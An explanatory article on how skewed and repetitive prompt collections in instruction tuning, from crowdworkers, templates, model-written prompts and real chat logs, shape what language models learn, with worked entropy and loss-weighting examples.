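# Balance and Diversity in Instruction-Tuning Data, and How Skewed Prompts Bias Models

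## Prompts, responses, and what balance and diversity mean

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on pairs of prompts and desired responses. It is the usual form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the step that first turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests. A prompt can be a question, a document with an instruction attached, or a broken piece of code, and the response is the text that the developers want the model to produce for it. The chosen prompts are never an even sample of what people ask. Some requests appear thousands of times in slightly different words while others are missing, and both the repetition and the omissions can affect the trained model.

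Before this step, pretraining taught the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training stages after pretraining, compares how two models respond to the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which adds instruction tuning and later stages, writes two sentences about Bush's presidency and stops.

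Those later stages are mainly preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In preference tuning, people or AI models compare responses, and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones, often using a reward model trained to score responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and is rewarded for correct answers. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Every stage needs prompts, so a skewed collection can affect the model more than once. But Lambert notes that later stages let a model recover from some of the noise in SFT.

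### What each example weighs in training

During SFT the model reads a prompt and the beginning of the desired response, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually comes next. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

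$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right), \qquad T=\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i .$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its response, $n_i$ is the length of that response, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average.

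The sum runs over response tokens only. Developers usually mask the prompt tokens, so the model reads them but is not penalized for failing to predict them. The prompts still matter because the model learns to produce each response given its prompt. In conversations with several turns, developers mask the user's turns and train on either the last reply or every reply. With the second option, one long conversation from one user on one subject counts many times.

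Masking is a convention and may not be the best setting. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models, using 35 weightings for each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The conventional weighting never had the best average over five benchmarks, and the best weighting for each pairing beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of 35 runs, picked afterwards on the same benchmarks, with one fixed setting. In three of the 15 pairings, the gain was under 1%. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) had earlier found in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* that a small weight on prompt tokens helped with multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks when the training responses were short. Giving prompt tokens any weight trains the model to predict the prompts as well, so overused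 wording in them affects the loss directly.

With ordinary masking, grouping the terms of the loss by kind of prompt gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \frac{T_k}{T}\,\bar{\ell}_k ,$$

where $T_k$ is the number of response tokens belonging to kind $k$ and $\bar{\ell}_k$ is the average loss on those tokens. So each kind weighs in proportion to its response tokens. The number of examples matters only through the tokens they bring. Take 1,000 prompts on ten subjects, 100 per subject, where the programming responses run to 900 tokens and all the others to 100. Programming is a tenth of the examples and half of the loss. (Weight in the loss is still only a rough guide to influence, since tokens that the model already predicts well barely move its parameters. Nine hundred tokens of routine code may teach less than their number suggests.)

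Developers can also average the loss in other ways. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, covers the main options with one formula, which gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $n_i^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the token average above, $\alpha=0$ weights every example equally, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ lies in between. With the same data as in the programming example, programming accounts for 50%, 10% and 25% of the loss under these three settings, respectively.

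Both extremes cause problems. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which describes another model for text and images, used SFT examples whose lengths differed by up to a factor of a hundred. It reports that long examples dominate under token averaging and that equal weights per example encourage brevity, presumably because each token of a short response then counts for more. It uses the square-root compromise instead.

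NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of SFT, with no correction for length, left the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, such as giving a brief answer about a long document. The developers added a second stage that averages the loss within each conversation before averaging across conversations, and performance on those tasks recovered. That stage also added new examples of up to 512,000 tokens, so the change in averaging may not explain the whole recovery.

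### The terms

A *prompt distribution* is the share of each kind of prompt in a dataset, where the kinds can be subjects, tasks, wordings, languages or sources. For example, according to Lambert, one stage of training DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. A *reference distribution* is the shares we want the data to have, such as those of real use. *Balance* is how closely a dataset's shares match the reference distribution, and a *skew* is a departure from it. *Coverage* is whether each kind that matters appears at all. *Diversity* is how many different things a dataset contains and how different they are from one another.

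The literature does not use "balance" and "diversity" consistently. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorts instructions by 18 cognitive abilities, 33 subject domains and 16 task types, which makes 9,504 possible combinations. It defines coverage as the fraction of those combinations that a dataset contains, and balance as the entropy of their shares (defined below), which is highest when all the combinations present are equally common. This definition makes equal shares the ideal, and a dataset can also raise its balance score by containing more combinations. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019), which draws on ecology and economics, also uses balance to mean evenness, and treats it as one of three components of diversity, along with the number of types and how much they differ. Evenness is worth measuring, but it compares a dataset with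 one particular reference, equal shares, and calling it balance hides that choice.

Quality is separate from diversity and refers to whether each example's response is correct and free of noise. A set of accurate encyclopedia articles has high quality but little variety of style, while a broad sample of the web tends to have more variety but lower quality. Wu (2026) distinguishes the two this way in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, but notes that the field has no agreed definition of quality and that some researchers count diversity as part of it. Quality and diversity can conflict in practice because aggressive filtering for quality tends to remove rare subjects and unusual phrasing.

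Repeating every example in a dataset ten times increases its quantity tenfold but doesn't change the share of each kind of prompt or the dataset's coverage. Near-duplicates, which differ only trivially, also raise the count while adding little coverage, and they skew the shares when they cluster in one kind of prompt.

### Three sets of 1,000 prompts

Suppose three datasets each contain 1,000 prompts on the same ten subjects, with responses of equal quality.

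| Set | Prompts per subject | Opening words | Entropy by subject | Effective number of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 on each | varied | 2.30 | 10 |
| B | 910 on one, 10 on each of the other nine | varied | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| C | 100 on each | always the same | 2.30 | 10 |

Quantity, quality and coverage of subjects cannot tell these sets apart. Entropy, a measure from information theory, picks out B. If $p_k$ is the share of kind $k$, then

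$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when one kind makes up the whole dataset, and it reaches $\ln K$ when $K$ kinds have equal shares. An entropy of 0.50 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an *effective number*, $e^{H}$, which is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy. Van Dam points out that if two collections have the same shares but no kinds in common, pooling them equally doubles the effective number, as one would want.

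For set A, each subject contributes $-0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.230$ to the entropy, so the ten together contribute 2.303, and $e^{2.303}=10$. For set B, the big subject contributes $-0.91\ln 0.91 = 0.086$ and each small one contributes $-0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.046$. The total is $0.086 + 9\times 0.046 = 0.500$, and $e^{0.500}$ is about 1.65, so by this measure B is less varied than a dataset split evenly between two subjects. The nine small subjects supply more than four fifths of B's entropy with 9% of its prompts.

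Set C gets the same scores as A, but it should score lower. Suppose every prompt in C opens with "Write a short paragraph about". Sorted by opening words, C has only one kind of prompt and an effective number of 1, which the subject counts don't show. Every response in the loss follows those same words, so the training includes no example of how to handle a pasted contract, a half-finished sentence or an angry correction, though the model may still cope with them thanks to pretraining.

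Checking subject and form separately would catch C but miss other skews. A dataset could have ten subjects and ten forms of request, all with equal shares, but pair each subject with its own form, so that every history prompt is a multiple-choice question and every cooking prompt asks for a list. The effective number would be 10 by subject and 10 by form, but only 10 of the 100 possible combinations would occur. If the dataset mixed subject and form freely, its effective number of combinations would be 100. This is a good reason to count combinations, as Mo and colleagues do.

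An effective number also depends on how finely one sorts the prompts. Splitting B's dominant subject into ten equal subtopics raises B's effective number from 1.65 to about 13.4, above A's 10, even though the prompts are the same. Splitting all of A's subjects the same way raises A's to 100. The number also depends on the unit being counted. If A's programming responses are the 900-token ones from the earlier example, weighting subjects by response tokens lowers A's effective number from 10 to 6. Entropy also does not account for similarity between categories, so physics and chemistry count as no more alike than physics and poetry. Other diversity formulas try to account for it.

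### Why equal shares are only one choice

Set B is the better dataset for some purposes, even though set A looks healthier. Suppose that 91% of the requests to a tax assistant concern income tax and 1% concern each of nine other taxes. If the subjects in set B are those ten taxes, it matches this use exactly. In set A, 810 of the 1,000 prompts would have to change subject to match it. Lambert advises choosing prompts from a distribution similar to the tasks the model will face, which favors set B here.

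Real use of general assistants is also uneven, and the mix varies by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. Requests involving images and other media make up 7.8% of messages worldwide, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. These figures cover only accounts managed by individuals, not enterprise customers or the coding agent Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). For Claude, by contrast, coding was the top application in February 2026, at 35%, The Decoder reported.

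These shares also change over time. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of use on Claude.ai in November 2025 and 19% three months later. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the fall to coding work moving to its API, where the agent Claude Code splits a job into many small calls that the analysis labels as distinct tasks. Anyone who takes real use as the reference therefore has to choose which users and which month to measure, and decide what counts as one request.

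A developer may also have good reasons to depart from current use. NVIDIA gave agentic tasks a much larger share of the data for *Nemotron 3 Super* than for its predecessor because it wanted the new model to do that kind of work. Some rare requests also matter far more than their frequency suggests, and Wu says models neglect these when they specialise in common tasks. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from someone at risk of self-harm. A random sample of 1,000 real prompts then has a 37% chance of containing no such request. NVIDIA's safety data deliberately include prompts that classifiers flag for self-harm risk, with responses that offer supportive resources such as helplines.

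A developer can formalise the adjustment by setting each kind of request's reference share in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the harm a bad response would do. If a bad answer to the one-in-1,000 request is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary bad answer, its share rises from 0.1% to just under 5%. The developer can measure frequency from usage logs, but the factor of 50 is a judgement about harm. Choosing 10 instead would give such requests about 1% of the dataset, while choosing 500 would give them a third.

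## How people, templates and models produce lopsided prompt collections

After settling on reference shares, a developer usually sends out a request for data, has people or models write prompts in response, and then runs software that multiplies, filters and merges the results. Each step can shift the shares, mostly without anyone intending it.

In the commercial version that Lambert describes, a lab and a data vendor agree on a detailed instruction document, and the vendor's workers follow it when they write prompts. Writing prompts is now one of the main jobs that labs pay people for, and Lambert says those prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics". So it matters how the document influences the workers.

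### Writers copy the examples in their instructions

The best evidence on this comes from an older kind of dataset. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading a short task description and a few sample questions. For each benchmark, the researchers searched the sample questions for repeated strings of two or more words, merged close variants, and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then searched the finished benchmark for that pattern.

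On average, the dominant pattern covered 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of what the workers then wrote. In QUOREF, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a phrase in a passage refers to, "What is the name" and its close variants opened four of the 11 samples (36%) and about 59% of the collected questions. The dominant pattern also became more common in four other benchmarks. In most of the rest, it became somewhat less common but stayed dominant.

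Some of these patterns are very loose. For several benchmarks the pattern is just "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many English questions start that way regardless of the samples, so the 60.5% overstates how much the workers copied. The narrower patterns are better evidence of copying. In the part of the MC-TACO benchmark about how long events last, all three samples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" instead.

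Parmar and colleagues also tested this directly by having ten graduate students write five questions for each of two tasks, with and without samples in the instructions.

| Task | Dominant pattern | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (event duration) | "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| QUOREF | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The samples also cut the number of different patterns from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. Each percentage is based on only about 50 questions, and the writers were students of language processing, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the differences are large and in the same direction in both tasks. The 38% also suggests that people favour some wordings even when they haven't seen any samples.

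To see how this affects models, the researchers took seven of the benchmarks and trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. The models were mainly two sizes of T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters in its base version and 770 million in its large one. The average F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing content, was lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, by 24.5% for the base models and 8.3% for the large ones.

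That comparison overstates the large models' advantage because the base average includes DROP, a numerical reasoning benchmark on which the score fell by 58%, and the large average leaves it out. Without DROP, the base loss is about 16%. With BART, another model family, the losses were 27.9% for base and 22.2% for large, so size helped less. When the T5 experiments used the full training data, including questions outside the pattern, the losses shrank to 7.1% for base and 2.6% for large. Some of the remaining loss may be because the unusual questions are harder.

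The results for the models are dated, because those models had under a billion parameters and the researchers trained each one for a single narrow task. Current models are trained on so many ways of asking a question that an unfamiliar opening should affect them much less. But better models don't stop prompt writers from imitating the samples they are shown. Repeating the study today would require both the instruction documents that vendors gave their workers and the prompts those workers wrote. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so whether this kind of instruction bias still shapes current assistants is an open question.

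### A few people write most of the examples

Individual writers also affect what a collection contains. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three benchmarks that record who wrote each example. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the five most productive of 132 writers wrote about 70% of the questions. In MNLI, a much larger collection of sentence pairs with 380 writers, the top five wrote about 22%.

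The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to identify from the text alone which of the top five writers had written an example, or whether someone else had. On CommonsenseQA, it identified them with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it scored 0.8 for the writer who had produced 24% of the examples. On MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

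They also tested whether models generalize to writers whose questions were not in the training data. For OpenBookQA they held out five groups of five less prolific writers, and accuracy on the held-out questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed, with gains in some groups. To check whether new writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one prolific writer's questions into the training set, removed other questions to keep its size constant, and tested on that writer's remaining questions. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which harder questions alone would not explain. It barely changed on MNLI, and Geva and colleagues suggest this was because MNLI is larger and its examples are spread more evenly across writers.

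For instruction tuning, it is therefore useful to know how many people wrote the prompts in a dataset, as well as how many prompts it contains. Ten thousand prompts from five people may vary less in wording than two thousand from five hundred people.

### Who wrote three early instruction sets

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on prompts from about 40 contractors and from customers who used its early models through an API. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for supervised training, or 89%. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The well-known table of InstructGPT's use cases shows how contractors categorized the customers' prompts in the reward model data.

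| Use case | Typical request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | write a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | answer from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | list five ideas | 11.2% |
| Chat | continue a conversation | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | translate or change the tone | 6.6% |
| Summarization | shorten an article | 4.2% |
| Classification | label the sentiment of a tweet | 3.5% |
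| Other | | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | answer from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | list the place names in an article | 1.9% |

The 10 use cases have an effective number of about 6. OpenAI had already evened out the sources somewhat by taking at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation and dropping any prompt that appeared in full inside another.

The contractors wrote a different mix of prompts from the customers. OpenAI asked them to invent arbitrary but varied tasks, to write an instruction with several worked examples, or to imitate a use that a customer had described. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9% of the supervised training prompts, which came mostly from contractors, and in 6.9% of the reward model's prompts, which came mostly from customers. OpenAI had screened the contractors for their skill at recognising and handling sensitive material, so the gap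 probably reflects what people think of when asked to invent a task. Closed tasks, which can be answered from the supplied text, made up 27% of the supervised set and 19% of the reward model's.

Roughly 96% of the prompts were in English, and possibly more, since the language classifier made mistakes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which compares the participants in early human-feedback studies, reports that 19 of the 40 contractors answered a survey, and about three quarters of those were under 35.

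Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reported that Databricks, a data-software company, asked its 5,000 employees to write questions with answers, summaries, creative pieces and whatever else they thought an AI could learn from. The resulting dataset, Dolly, has about 15,000 examples. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, thousands of employees contributed, and they wrote within categories borrowed from InstructGPT. The catalogue lists seven of these, which do not include chat or rewriting. The habits of OpenAI's early customers therefore influenced what kinds of request an unrelated company collected, and requests outside those categories were likely to be missing from the dataset.

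OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had far more contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages. English and Spanish dominate, English because of the online community where the project began, and Spanish because prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized it.

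The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. In a survey on the project's Discord chat server, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the total, and Kilcher and colleagues note that the method favours active members. But active members matter most here, because a small number of them wrote much of the data. The project gave points for completed tasks and published leaderboards, which probably encouraged this concentration.

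Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers had to choose by lottery which ones would become conversations. When they released the data, 52,159 prompts were still in the lottery, against 10,968 finished conversation trees. The lottery limited the number of prompts but did not balance their mix. If one volunteer writes 5% of the prompts, about 5% of those chosen will be theirs. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that drawing a random Wikipedia page to set the subject of a conversation could reduce such biases. Subjects would then depend less on the volunteers' interests, although Wikipedia has its own mix of subjects.

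### One template, thousands of prompts

A template is fixed wording with a slot for content that changes. A developer with 5,000 labeled film reviews can use the template "Is this review positive or negative?" to turn them into 5,000 prompts in seconds. A check for exact duplicates finds none, since every review is different.

Suppose a dataset already has 5,000 prompts, each with its own wording, and the developer adds those 5,000. The dataset doubles in size. Sorted by wording, though, half of it is now a single kind, and the entropy is

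$$H = \tfrac12\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln 10{,}000 = 4.95,$$

which gives an effective number of about 141. It was 5,000 before.

Much of the early instruction data came from existing research datasets, so it reflected researchers' interests. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) complained in *Self-Instruct* that human-written instructions mostly covered popular tasks from language research, which lean towards classification, a task few members of the public give a chatbot.

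InstructGPT's supervised data had a milder form of the same multiplication. When a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI turned each example into a separate training item, with the others as context, so an instruction with five examples became five items. This is partly why contractors account for so many of the supervised prompts.

Developers can also use several templates for the same content. When Wang and colleagues trained on their own data, they sometimes put "Task:" before the instruction or "Input:" before the content, and they varied the line breaks. This makes a model less dependent on one layout but doesn't vary the requests themselves.

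### Prompts that models write

*Self-Instruct* was an attempt to escape the narrowness of human-written instructions by having a model write them. The process went as follows:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the human seeds and two that the model had written earlier, and had it continue with new ones.
3. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and responses for each new instruction.
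4. A filter discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones, and the survivors joined the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions. The setup closely resembles that of the crowdworkers, who also saw a few samples and had to produce more of the same kind.

To measure variety, the researchers used a parser to find each instruction's main verb and its object, as in "write a story". About half of the instructions had this form. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered 14% of the whole dataset. So at most 80 verb-object pairs account for about 7,300 instructions, more than a quarter of those with this form. The researchers took this as a sign of diversity, but that is hard to judge without the same count for 52,000 human requests.

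The similarity filter was weaker than it looks. It rejected a new instruction if its ROUGE-L score with any existing one reached 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Set C in the previous section includes "Write a short paragraph about the causes of the French Revolution" and "Write a short paragraph about how bread rises". These prompts have 11 and 8 words and share the first five, so their score is $2\times5/(11+8)=0.53$ and both would stay in. Nearly all of set C could pass the filter.

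The method also produced skewed answers, because GPT-3 tended to favour one label when it wrote the input first. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an input to match, though they still list balanced labels as a difficulty. They also expected the method to help most with requests that are common in the pretraining text and to be brittle on unusual ones.

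Alpaca, a Stanford model from March 2023, made the approach famous. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same 175 seeds with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and got 52,000 instructions for less than $500. According to the project's code page, *Stanford Alpaca*, generating 20 instructions at once helped reduce the cost. The team also stopped treating classification tasks separately, which removed the step that had countered the one-sided labels. The 52,000 instructions are unique, as Taori and colleagues say, but only in the sense that none is an exact copy of another.

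Later projects inherited these choices. *REFINE-AF* (2025) reuses Alpaca's generation prompt and still checks variety by plotting the top 20 verbs and their objects. *SeRL* (2025), which trains a model on problems the model has written itself, filters instructions with rules that each have a sensible purpose but leave a gap in coverage. It keeps the ROUGE-L limit of 0.7 and extends a list of forbidden words from *Self-Instruct*, rejecting instructions that contain words such as "image", "map", "file" or "plot" because they may refer to things that a text model can't see or do. This rule would also reject a question about the plot of a novel. Other rules remove instructions that have more than 150 words or fewer than three, or that start with a non-English character.

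In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave several models a short summary of what a real user wanted and had them play that user. Real people's opening messages scored 94.0 on a measure of how little the wording overlaps between messages, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and 66.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The prompts for these two models had explicitly encouraged human habits such as brevity and occasional typos. Since the summaries supplied the goals, the gap mostly concerns wording. If a model also chose what to ask about, its requests could well be even less varied.

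The same experiment suggests that the sameness comes from training models as assistants. When Naous and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters on the users' side of real conversations, it scored 94.6, level with people. Its messages were also harder for an assistant to handle. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on simulated mathematics and coding conversations when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the trained user model did. Synthetic prompts apparently leave out much of what makes real requests difficult.

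### Real conversations are skewed too

Collecting real conversations can make a prompt collection less lopsided, because it brings in requests that nobody would invent. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, the best-known public collection, by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record the conversations. They gathered a million conversations and found more diverse prompts and more languages than in the other chat datasets they compared.

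But much of it is repetition. When Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, 384,336 remained, about a fifth fewer. Software produces a good part of such repetition. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses WildChat to test explanations of model behaviour, describes large families of nearly identical prompts from image-generation and data-labelling bots. Other clusters come from requests that are popular among people. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows one cluster of users asking for prompts to paste into the image generator Midjourney, and another of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a separate collection of a million conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of repeated prompts, both within a month and from one month to the next, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models'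 answers.

WildChat's users are also unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later version of WildChat, containing 4.8 million conversations, with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used a model to label each conversation by subject. Among users active on at most ten days, each subject's share of conversations differed widely between the two datasets.

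| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heaviest users, which makes sense because people had to find the free service on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers. Copilot is also a skewed reference, because it belongs to a search engine and looking up facts made up about half or more of its use. A developer who trained on WildChat to serve the general public would still give programming and fiction a great deal of weight.

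The mix of requests also changed over time, with text generation rising from 23% of WildChat conversations in March 2023 to 55% by the end of August 2024. After that, traffic from automated templates, for jobs such as translation, grew so much that Hicke and Tomlinson left the later months out of their main analysis. They report that another study of WildChat, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), found that individual users settle into their way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. A hundred conversations from one person therefore add much less variety of wording than one conversation each from a hundred people.

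Cleaning can remove some of this repetition but add its own skew. *Would this change your answer?* grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. This works well against bots with long templates but would do little to set C, whose shared opening is only 29 characters long. The paper also dropped very short prompts, which tend to get generic responses, and very long ones, which take more compute to process. That is reasonable for its experiment, but a training set cleaned the same way would lose many of the half-finished sentences and pasted contracts that real users send.

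## How shares in the data become tendencies in the model

The argument that skewed prompts bias a model has three steps. Common kinds of example contribute most of the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on common prompts also changes its answers to others. Each step generally holds but has exceptions, which help explain why some skews do much more damage than others.

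### Testing the argument step by step

Since the loss is a weighted sum over kinds of prompt, so is its gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\sum_k\frac{T_k}{T}\,\nabla\bar{\ell}_k .$$

Early in training, a kind of example that makes up 90% of the response tokens usually supplies most of the gradient. Its share shrinks as the model learns it, because a token's contribution to the gradient at the model's output is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model now gives the right token a 95% chance on the common kind and a 55% chance on everything else. The common kind contributes $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ and the rest contributes $0.1\times0.45=0.045$, so the two contribute equally.

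The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how evenly a model learns common and rare items. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that under plain gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on rare words than on common ones. The gap is smaller with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learns rare and common classes more evenly than Adam does. These results concern rare words and classes, and may not hold for rare kinds of request.

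The second step, that prompts share parameters, has a convenient formula. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a small training step on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the change in the predictions for another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

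$\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a parameter change made for $x$ carries over to $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probability. If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, training on $x$ barely changes the answer to $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests. It applies the formula only to the first token of a response, since later tokens also depend on the earlier ones.

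Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this carry-over directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In each experiment, they mixed one of 1,320 mostly odd texts into ordinary training data for a model from the PaLM 2, Gemma or Llama family. After learning a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

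A text could spread after only three presentations, even with 20 batches of training data between one and the next. The texts that spread were those whose key word the model had given a probability below about 1 in 1,000. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that spread most so that they led up to the key word more gradually, the spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two model families. So the low probability likely helps cause the spread, although the researchers could not explain how. A few strange examples can therefore have more influence than their share of the data suggests.

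It is easy to confirm that training a model on some prompts changes its answers to others, but hard to predict whether those answers will get better or worse. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets and tested each model on a range of tasks. Training on code raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 9.8% to 19.2%. Training the model to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases cut accuracy on product reviews from 63.6% to 12.1%.

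Skewed data can bias a model through three mechanisms. The model's default can shift towards answers that were frequent in training. The model can also learn a shortcut that ties an answer to an incidental cue in the prompt. Finally, it can apply the nearest pattern it learned in training when a prompt falls in a gap in the data.

### Shifted defaults

Bayes' rule describes how a default combines with evidence. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no",

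$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{no}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{yes})}{P(x\mid\text{no})} .$$

The first factor on the right comes from the shares of the answers, and the second from the content of the prompt. The first factor is 4 if 80% of the training answers are "yes", and 1 if the shares are equal. For a question whose content favours "no" by 2 to 1, the 80% share makes the odds of "yes" $4\times\tfrac12=2$, a probability of 67%. With equal shares, the probability would be 33%.

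| Evidence against "yes" | P(yes), equal shares | P(yes), 80% "yes" in training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 4% |

The model's default answer matters most for ambiguous questions and barely affects clear ones. Always choosing the likelier answer makes the effect larger, because a model that favors "yes" 2 to 1 on ambiguous questions will then answer "yes" to all of them. Whether this is a bias depends on the reference distribution. If the correct answer to 80% of real questions is "yes", the model is right to lean toward "yes".

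A model that minimized the loss perfectly would reproduce these odds, because the loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Real models approximate these odds, and they may apply the learned default only to prompts that resemble the training prompts.

Krishna and colleagues changed the balance of positive and negative reviews in a set of customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. In the original set, about 81% were positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral. The researchers made a second version in which half were negative, fine-tuned a model on each version, and tested both models on other classification tasks.

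| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original Flipkart mix | Half negative | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (2 labels) | 51.5% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 50% |
| Amazon product reviews (5 labels) | 31.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% | 20% |
| Toxic text (2 labels) | 38.5% | 39.1% or 49.1% | 50.1% | 50% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that balancing may help with toxicity detection, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives two different scores for the original mix, so the improvement is either 11 points or 1, and the score after balancing is no better than guessing. The clear result is a 19-point loss on film reviews.

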